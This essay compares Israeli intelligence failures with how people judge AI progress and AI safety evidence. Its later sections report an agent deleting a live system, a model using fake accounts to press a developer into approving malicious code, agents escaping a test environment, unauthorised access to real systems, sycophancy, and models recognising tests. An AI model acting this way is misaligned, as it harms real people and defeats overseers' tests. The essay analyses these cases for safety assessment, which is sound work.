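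1. List all the reasonable hypotheses, preferably with people who see the problem differently.
2. List the important evidence and arguments, including things one would expect to see but does not.
3. Draw a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and mark whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis.
4. Revise the hypotheses, and remove evidence that does not help to tell them apart.
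5. Judge how likely each hypothesis is by trying to disprove it. The best one usually has the least evidence against it.
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few items that might be wrong or planted.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the less likely ones.
8. Say what future events would change the conclusion.

The fifth step matters most because it directs attention to the evidence against a favoured theory. Part of a table for 5 October 1973 might have looked like this, with ratings chosen for illustration.

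| Evidence | Egyptian exercise | Fear of an Israeli attack | Egypt and Syria will attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging equipment at the canal | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Syrian artillery moved forward | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Soviet families leaving | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Egyptian officers given leave for a pilgrimage | Consistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |

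One item, the pilgrimage, counts against an attack, while two items count against each of the other hypotheses. The pilgrimage was part of Egypt's deception plan, so an analyst who took the sixth step seriously might have discounted it. But the result depends on the ratings, and the method does not prevent an analyst's theory from influencing them. An analyst who thought that a frightened army might bring up bridges to counterattack would rate the first row differently, and the gap would close.

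Experiments have given ACH modest support at best. Cheikes and colleagues asked 24 people about the explosion on the USS *Iowa*, partly to test the method. It reduced the bias towards a favoured explanation only among participants who had never worked as analysts, although Heuer designed it for analysts.

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, ran a more demanding test with 50 intelligence analysts. One group had just trained in ACH and used it, while the other used no particular method. The analysts estimated how likely a person was to belong to each of four tribes, given the size of each tribe and how common various characteristics were in it. The researchers had set these numbers, so they could calculate the correct probabilities. The ACH group was better at judging which information was useful, but the other group's probabilities were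 slightly more accurate.

Simple arithmetic helped much more than ACH. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61%. Averaging works because some people guess too high and others too low. It would not have helped much in 2023 if Bar-Joseph is right that most of Aman was wrong in the same direction.

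In another paper, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) examined the written reasoning of 50 analysts, probably the same ones. Those trained in ACH skipped some of its steps. The evidence that ACH reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent. A later experiment by Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) found that ACH did not help people allow for pieces of evidence being related. This is a serious weakness when judging an enemy's army, because one exercise can account for a dozen signs.

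None of this shows that ACH would fail in a real crisis. The tribe problem took one sitting, gave the analysts every hypothesis in advance and contained no deception. Heuer hoped that ACH would make people think of possibilities they had missed and leave a record that others could criticise, and a puzzle with four fixed answers cannot measure either. The analysts also had no view that they had defended for years in front of their superiors. But this last difference could easily make ACH less effective in practice, because an analyst with a reputation at stake has more reason to fill in the table to favour his own view.

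### Choosing different people

By 2023 Bar-Joseph had lost confidence in the structural explanations he gave in 1998. In his preface he traces the failure to individuals such as Zeira and Bendman, who distorted reality to fit their ideas and held key posts from which they could determine how a whole group thought. On this view, Aman should choose more carefully whom it promotes.

The best evidence for selecting people comes from forecasting tournaments that an American intelligence research agency funded between 2011 and 2015. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers put roughly the most accurate 2% of their volunteers into teams, and they remained well ahead of the others in later years. They tended to be open to evidence against their views. Some people are therefore reliably better at forecasting, and an agency could find them by scoring their forecasts. It would learn much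 less about how they handle surprise attacks, which are too rare to score.

The 2023 failure is a problem for Bar-Joseph's remedy. He acknowledges that nobody repeated Zeira's extraordinary conduct, and if most of the directorate was wrong, replacing one or two closed-minded men would not have been enough. He suggests that Aman's researchers may have been too alike, which encouraged conformity and defeated the mechanisms meant to produce disagreement. Kuperwasser also wants Aman to reconsider who sits on its research teams. This differs from promoting open-minded people, who can still share a mistake if they have the same training and sources.

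### Failures that nobody sees

Defenders can answer that the public learns only about the reforms' failures, since an attack that an enemy calls off leaves little trace.

Israel's discovery of a nuclear reactor in Syria is probably the best example of Aman correcting a mistaken theory in time. Until mid-2003, Aman's researchers had only a few circumstantial reports and thought the danger of a Syrian nuclear programme was close to nil. A small group in the branch that studied nuclear weapons, led by a major, proposed that Syria might be building something and persisted despite their colleagues' scorn. By 2006 the question had become central to Aman's work, and by early 2007 it was clear that the reactor existed. *The Devil's Advocate* gives the Review Department only a small part in this. The credit belongs to specialists who doubted the estimate in their own field and could look for evidence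 themselves, rather than only criticise other people's.

The argument from unseen successes is reasonable, but a useless department would also have no visible successes. According to INSS's reviewer, *The Devil's Advocate* treats the department's survival for five decades as a sign that Israel needs it. But an army might also keep a small unit because it is cheap and nobody wants to be blamed for closing it. Better evidence would come from comparing the estimates in Aman's files before and after the department objected, including the cases in which the department was wrong. In 2023 Bar-Joseph did not know whether anyone had ever studied this thoroughly.

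After the October 7 attack, the head of Aman strengthened the Review Department. Dozens of intelligence reservists nevertheless complained to the State Comptroller that the army still stifled dissent, according to Ynetnews' *Israeli intelligence reservists allege IDF stuck in pre-October 7 mindset, demand accountability*. The former deputy foreign minister proposes an independent body outside the defence establishment, with access to every agency's raw material. Its staff would not depend on the head of Aman for promotion or on his analysts for summaries, but they would still need a prime minister willing to hear that his policy was based on a mistake.

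Israel set up the Agranat Commission within weeks of the 1973 war. Three years after the Hamas attack, Israel had no comparable state inquiry. In *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* (Helm, 2026), government critics said the delay made lost evidence and confused testimony more likely.

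## Assumptions about what AI can do, and the evidence against them

Historians can compare Aman's theory with what Egypt did. Most beliefs about artificial intelligence are about the future and cannot be checked yet, but there is already a lot of evidence against two common assumptions. One is that progress will be slow or is about to stall. The other is that rising test scores will bring matching effects in the world. People who reject one often hold the other, and the two camps accuse each other of ignoring the evidence.

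### What would count as a conception

The two wars suggest how to judge such accusations. An assumption works like a conception when people explain away contrary results and keep the assumption after the conditions they stated for it have failed. Aman did both on 5 October 1973, when it attributed the Egyptian deployment to fear of Israel and kept its estimate although nearly every sign of war on its own list had appeared. Stalin's government likewise treated the absence of German demands as a reason for calm.

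People who reinterpret evidence against their assumption are sometimes right, since most military exercises really are exercises. It helps to ask whether they would have dismissed the same evidence if it had supported their assumption. It also helps to ask whether they have said what result would change their minds, because otherwise they can reinterpret any result to fit.

A wrong forecast doesn't by itself show that anyone filtered the evidence. If a perfect forecaster gives events a 2% chance, about one in fifty of them will still happen. To show filtering, one needs a record of what people did with the evidence as it arrived, such as Aman's digests. Memory is a poor substitute for such a record. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, a post on an online forum, describes its author's feeling that a little more effort would have been enough to foresee important developments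 in the Covid pandemic and in AI, but acknowledges that this may be hindsight bias.

### Comparing AI with surprise attacks

In *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a paper from Stanford's Hoover Institution, Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) group new technology, including AI, with surprise attacks such as those of 1973 and October 2023. They call a technological surprise "strategic" when it unexpectedly invalidates core planning assumptions, changes a whole field and demands a major response.

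The main AI example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025. American policymakers had assumed that China could not produce competitive AI at scale, and US export controls had limited its access to the most advanced chips. Chinese engineers responded by tailoring software to the chips they had, a decades-old technique that had gone out of fashion as computing power got cheaper. Papers, patents and commercial activity had publicly shown China's progress, and R1 did not shock most AI researchers.

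American officials thought China needed the best chips, but DeepSeek managed with less. In that respect, the case is quite close to that of 1973, when Aman thought Egypt needed long-range bombers and Sadat planned a war that did not require them.

But Aman's analysts had read the contrary reports and explained them away, which is the failure that the word "conception" describes. Langan Riekhof and Lin blame the American surprise partly on officials' lack of regular contact with researchers. Many of those officials may therefore not have seen the evidence, which is a different failure.

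Most technological surprises also involve no enemy commander. AI companies usually advertise their progress, so people who underestimate it can seldom blame concealment. But the companies have a commercial reason to exaggerate, and the Hoover paper notes that many advertised breakthroughs turn out to be hype. Readers of AI news therefore have to separate signal from noise, and some scepticism is reasonable. One of the paper's remedies is an official devil's advocate for policymakers. It cites Israel as a precedent, but Israel's experience with its Review Department is not very encouraging.

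### Forecasts of slow progress

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, is one of the best records of what informed people expected. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 89 experts took part over four months. The organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for giving reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

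The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 out of 172 questions that had known answers. Four of those 38 were about how well AI would do on particular tests. The last column below shows the likelihood ratio in favour of the experts' view, which is the experts' probability divided by the superforecasters'.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
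|---|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Its score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, together they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But better language models contributed to all four, much as a single military exercise can produce a dozen apparent signs of war, so their combined weight as evidence is probably closer to that of one result.

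The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts' was $3.50. It actually cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. So the participants did not generally doubt new technology, which makes their error about AI look more like an ordinary misjudgement.

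The tournament cannot show whether anyone filtered the evidence, because the forecasts stopped before most of it arrived. A better test would follow the same people over time. The superforecasters also gave only a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 the existence of artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. The experts gave 9%. Someone who now says 10% was wrong in 2022 but has updated, while anyone who still says 1% after seeing the Olympiad result should explain why.

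These results don't settle the larger argument about AI's dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the questions answered so far and their beliefs about long-term risks. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

Later progress looks even less like a slowdown. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) cites measurements of the software tasks that AI can complete with 50% reliability, with length defined as the time a skilled person would take. The length of these tasks has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three or four months since 2024. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's AI, Claude, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

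### How sceptics have responded

Some sceptics accept that these results count against their own side. Williams defends what he calls "responsible AI scepticism", but he concedes that the people he affectionately calls crazy seem to have the better record of forecasting capabilities. He cites the Olympiad and a 2021 scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo that has held up well.

Williams still doubts that AI will soon take over most of the work of building better AI, that this will quickly produce systems far beyond human ability, and that such systems will transform the world within a few years. He starts from the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. That is a fair reason for a low starting probability, but using it again to dismiss each new result would count the same doubt twice, as Aman nearly did. Williams seems to avoid this. He gives the results full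 weight, admits that none of his objections is decisive, and says they concern the speed and scale of change, not its direction.

He contrasts himself with people who claim that AI cannot do things it already does, or who confidently predict that deep learning, the method behind today's systems, is about to "hit a wall". Forecasters who keep postponing the date without lowering their confidence come close to holding a conception. They could still be right eventually, just as Germany did attack after at least 14 predicted dates had passed, but each year of rapid progress should make them less confident.

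Other people have publicly revised their views. Croxton (2026) reported in the *Defense One* article *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027.

Some critics of AI have made no forecast that recent progress could refute. Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) summarises an article by Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who helped popularise the description of language models as "stochastic parrots" in 2021. They now argue that policymakers worry too much about hypothetical superintelligence and too little about unreliable AI in high-stakes settings. AI's recent results in mathematics do not contradict this argument, because a system can prove theorems and still be unreliable in a military headquarters.

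People who expect powerful AI soon have also been accused of ignoring evidence. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* argues that effective altruists, many of whom are in this group, are overlooking "obvious warning signs" of a financial bubble, such as a lack of profits. It also claims that generative AI can do little of practical value for businesses. That claim is hard to maintain now that AI has found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software, one of the examples Williams gives. There could still be a bubble, because investors can overpay for a technology that works.

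The post's best argument is that optimists rely on artificial benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) that are poor predictors of how well AI does real work. Two randomised trials provide relevant evidence.

### Developers who thought they were faster

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 programmers working on large software projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. The researchers belong to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all the tasks, a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI.

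| Effect of AI on the time a task took | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Programmers' belief after the study | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The programmers' predictions of how long a task would take correlated reasonably well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). They misjudged only the effect of using AI. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less time writing code and looking things up, but more time writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

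I think it would be too harsh to call the programmers' belief a small conception, even though they kept it after hours of contrary experience. Each of them did a given task only once, so nobody could see how long it would have taken the other way. The evidence against their belief became visible only when the researchers compared the averages.

Becker and colleagues warned that the slowdown might not apply to smaller or less familiar projects, or to later models. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data from ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new programmers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out AI having no effect.

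A more serious problem with the follow-up was that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. METR concluded that AI probably helped more than the figures showed, but that its data were "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

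People have misreported this result in both directions. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, says that the follow-up left the estimate for the original group "essentially unchanged", but it went from 19% slower to 18% faster. *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post, says that people were wrongly presenting the 18% as an established speedup. Either error could be carelessness, but a reader who treats the slowdown among 16 programmers as decisive and ignores the reversal among ten of them, or does the opposite, is fitting the results to a theory.

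Programmers' own estimates remain far higher than anything the trials measured. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents said AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. The trial measured a slowdown at about the earlier date, but it studied different people and measured speed rather than value. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the trial.

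Faster programming may also create work elsewhere. The review cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Their individual gains persisted, but the time spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per developer and the number of incidents per code change all grew several times faster. Measures of individual speed can therefore overstate what an organisation gains. The data don't prove a net loss, because a large percentage rise in bugs may still be a small number of bugs.

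### Novices in a biology laboratory

The other trial tested whether AI systems that do well on biology exams help beginners do practical work. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. The participants spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 working on tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models with their safety filters switched off.

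Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Specialists and superforecasters had expected 27% and 12%. They underestimated how hard the work was and overestimated how much AI would help.

The lack of a significant difference is only weak evidence that AI had no effect. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It would have found no significant difference about 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds, and about 95% of the time if AI made no difference (allowing the usual 5% for false positives). The likelihood ratio favours no effect over a doubling by only about 1.5.

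The more detailed results suggest a modest benefit. People with AI were ahead of those without it at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and more of them succeeded at four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did not think their figures should be used as a worst-case estimate of the danger, because both models and users would improve.

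Unlike the programmers, novices who had AI came to think it less helpful between the second week and the eighth, while those without it grew more confident that it would have helped them. A novice whose cells keep dying gets clearer feedback than a programmer who finishes a task and can only guess how long it would have taken without AI. Both groups of novices rated YouTube the most useful resource.

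Both trials support the claim that test scores can exaggerate practical effects. But they tested models from the first half or the middle of 2025, more than a year before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Someone who cites them in late 2026 to show that AI has little effect is relying on old evidence, much as Aman relied on what Egypt had believed before October 1972.

### The dispute over the pace of AI's effects

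Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make a more careful argument that AI's effects will lag behind its capabilities. They call AI a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the speed of progress in capabilities will.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan sort opinions by whether people take seriously AI's transformative potential and whether they take seriously the bottlenecks between a capability and its effects. The people they call technological determinists accept the potential but expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. They place many AI chief executives in this group, along with some of the industry's strongest critics. Others take the bottlenecks so seriously that they treat existing institutions as fixed and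 want the technology to adapt to them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan want to take both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously. In medicine, for example, they accept that clinical trials would delay drugs discovered by AI, and ask how to make the trials faster.

Narayanan and Kapoor's position has been fairly stable. *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, already counted electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies and did not deny that AI could be transformative. That summer, OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor told readers who had moved towards their view because of this that they might have misunderstood it. This is good evidence against filtering, because they turned down support they could have claimed. If a weak model does not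 confirm their theory, it is fair to say that a strong one does not refute it.

Predictions of explosive progress often depend on recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and on open-ended ones. They asked AI agents to do open-ended research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and colleagues plan to keep testing their view by repeating the experiment regularly with better models.

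The Riemann proof fits this distinction, since a computer can check a proof. But people may call a task "easily checked" only after AI has succeeded at it. These planned tests reduce that risk by naming the open-ended tasks in advance. If reviewers begin to accept the papers and the theory does not change, the comparison with Aman's list of indicators will be fair.

Narayanan has made the bolder prediction elsewhere that even automating every task in most intellectual jobs would bring no sudden jump. He expects AI to take over whatever people can specify as a task, leaving humans the essential work in between that is hard to formalise. The first prediction could turn out false, but the second is harder to test, because anything AI learns to do can be called a task afterwards and whatever is left can be called the work in between.

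Early evidence on this point is mixed. Williams cites a November 2026 assessment by METR that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. If that is right, automating tasks has already sped up progress at least on benchmarks, but Narayanan's claim is mainly about effects outside the laboratory.

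His example from software is a problem for the other camp. He says many people expected that once AI wrote nearly all the code, software output would explode and programmers would become obsolete. Many companies have now roughly reached that point. They release software somewhat faster, but they still need programmers, and it is unclear how much users have gained. If he describes the expectation fairly, it has not come true. People who now expect the explosion at the next level of automation may be right, but they should say how long they would wait before changing their minds.

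## Assumptions about AI safety, and the evidence against them

AI companies test new models before release, assuming that a model which behaves well in tests will behave well in use. This is often true, but tests cover only the situations their designers thought of. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon coding agent that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025 and chose to delete the live system and rebuild it, causing a 13-hour outage. Bollinger and colleagues think this gap between laboratory tests and real workplaces is the central problem in detecting AI that escapes human control.

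The assumption would be a conception like Aman's if companies explained away results that contradicted it and kept holding it after the conditions they had set for it were no longer met.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains as pursuing human approval "single-mindedly". It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A week later OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

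OpenAI trains such a model partly by scoring its answers and adjusting it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score combines several reward signals, and the April update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

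Before the release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's standard test questions. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small group the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. The safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

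OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, in what it calls "vibe checks". Some of these testers were worried about the change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none named sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite these concerns because users in the trial had liked it, and it now says this was "the wrong call".

The trial was weaker evidence than it looked because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which training had just rewarded the model for earning. A model that flattered people was therefore about as likely to do well in the trial as one that helped them, and a larger trial would have had the same flaw. The testers judged the answers by a different standard, so their unease was more informative than it seemed.

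This is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI does not say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If they often had, overruling them in April was not bad reasoning. Their doubts did at least reach the people who made the decision, unlike the two papers that Lieutenant Siman-Tov wrote in Southern Command in 1973.

OpenAI also corrected itself quickly. On Sunday, two days after the release, it changed the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. It then started adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an optional early trial for users willing to give direct feedback. It also promised to block launches over problems such as deception, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. That promise will be hard to keep, because it matters only when a few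 people have vague doubts about a launch that all the other evidence supports.

### Why METR thought the risk was low

Users noticed the flattery within days. Misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, is a more serious worry because a badly misaligned model might show no obvious sign of it before doing great damage. Anthropic publishes reports on this risk, and METR, an outside organization, reviews them.

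In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned models would contribute to a catastrophe. METR agreed. In May 2026, however, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research, and judged that the argument did not adequately support the conclusion. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

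Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's verdict on the new estimate in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

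Aman's estimate also depended on a single reason, Egypt's lack of long-range bombers. METR's main reason for thinking the risk low may not last either. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the abilities models need for AI research were also getting harder to measure. Anthropic's best tests of these abilities had already saturated by August, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to register further improvement. METR's main reason is therefore weakening, and the tests that would show when it no longer holds are becoming less useful.

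Anthropic has thresholds meant to give early warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company had updated its threshold for automated AI research since its previous report. Changing a threshold can be an improvement, but when a company's models are approaching that threshold, outsiders will reasonably ask whether the models' progress prompted the change.

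In August Anthropic also disclosed that one of its classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous requests, had a gap that nobody had noticed for eleven months. People who believe a broken filter is working will be reassured when it raises no alarms, as Dayan and Elazar apparently were when the listening devices in Egypt produced no warnings. Here, though, the people responsible reported the gap themselves.

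METR's independence has limits. For the October review, it worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part but did neither, and METR kept all its conclusions. But a reviewer who sees only the company's own argument has the same handicap as Aman's Review Department, which worked largely from finished summaries. METR had much more of Anthropic's private data for the November review.

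### Models that can recognise a test

Good test results are less reassuring if a model can recognise a test and behaves better during the test than in actual use. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". Anthropic's August report lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious hidden flaw. A sound model passes a test 95% of the time, and a flawed one that cannot recognise the test passes 30% of the time. A pass then lowers the chance of a flaw to about 7%. Now suppose that a flawed model recognises the test 80% of the time and, when it does, passes as often as a sound one. A pass then lowers the chance of a flaw only to about 18%, so running the test achieves little.

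There is already a dispute of this kind. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, described how it had tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and it was given real internet access and run without its usual safeguards against hacking. In nine of 43 runs it went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

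Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised the evaluation. Both explanations predict good behaviour in the test, so repeating it will not show which is right. Researchers would have to compare the results with how the models behave in ordinary use, or in tests that look just like it.

### How a safety case can mislead

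A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Anthropic's August report takes this form and makes eight main claims about misalignment. The third is that severe, hidden misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this claim with evidence from earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, the way it trained the new models, and direct tests of them. From each kind of evidence alone, it concludes only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

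Four moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent. But if Anthropic's methods cannot detect well-hidden misalignment, the earlier models and the new ones would both have looked sound for the same reason.

Critics of safety cases object that the format starts from the conclusion. Writers look for evidence to support each claim, and everything they find makes the document more persuasive, while often nobody is assigned to collect evidence for the opposite view. In Heuer's method for intelligence analysis, analysts instead look for the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Safety case writers can be honest and still examine unwelcome evidence more strictly than welcome evidence, as people did in Edwards and Smith's experiments.

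Listing objections does not solve the problem if they don't affect the answer. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complains that the August report concedes objections without changing its conclusions. Aman's digest of 5 October 1973 had the same fault. The August report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which concerns Claude's own safety. Claude's approval would be weak evidence, because a misaligned model might well approve too.

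Still, Anthropic raised its estimate from "very low" to "low", and a written argument gives critics specific claims to dispute. Because Anthropic had set out its case claim by claim, Jurkovic and colleagues could say which parts they accepted.

AI companies could easily adapt the checks that intelligence analysts use. A company could state in advance which result would overturn each claim, and pay people outside the team to make the case against it. Israel's experience with devil's advocacy suggests that those people would need their own access to the evidence and some influence over the decision.

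Bollinger and colleagues borrow from intelligence work more directly. After interviewing 14 specialists, they drew up a list of 12 observable signs that an AI system may be escaping human control. One is a conversation, posted online by a user, in which a model behaves manipulatively. Another is work far more thorough than the task required. The list resembles a list of war indicators, and it relies on how AI behaves in use. They want people independent of AI companies to monitor these signs. But nobody has yet tested the list against a confirmed case, and many of the most informative signs are in companies' private records.

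Anthropic's review of its cybersecurity tests shows the value of searching for contrary evidence and of letting outsiders see it. In July 2026 the company searched about 141,000 test records and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some records. Staff noticed the missing records in August while assembling material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious.

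### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviewers also depend on employees willing to talk to them. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that its work required a high degree of trust. It did not specify what the three had done.

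The researchers dispute this. In July OpenAI had revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI, and the researchers said in their open letter that he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

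The letter went to OpenAI's safety committees, among others. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) quotes the letter's warning that the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak".

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the three shared, and both accounts may be partly true. The head of Aman's Syrian branch did act without permission when he alerted Northern Command in 1973, but his warning still deserved attention.

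The effect on colleagues does not depend on whether OpenAI was justified. If employees think they could lose their jobs for being frank with METR, METR will hear fewer complaints, even if there are problems to report. A lack of complaints is then weaker evidence that all is well.

### Seeing concealment everywhere

People who believe that AI models are hiding bad goals can also filter evidence, taking misbehavior as proof and good behavior as concealment. Stalin treated British warnings in much the same way. The more urgent a warning was, the more it looked to him like a provocation.

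Under the rules of probability, good and bad behaviour in a test cannot both be evidence that a model is misaligned. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is misaligned and a 25% chance that it will misbehave in a test, and would raise the chance of misalignment to 80% if it misbehaved. Good behaviour must then lower that chance to 40%, because the two possible figures, weighted by their probabilities, must average 50% (0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40%). If the model can recognise tests, good behaviour may be very weak evidence against misalignment, but it cannot be evidence of misalignment merely because a schemer would also behave well.

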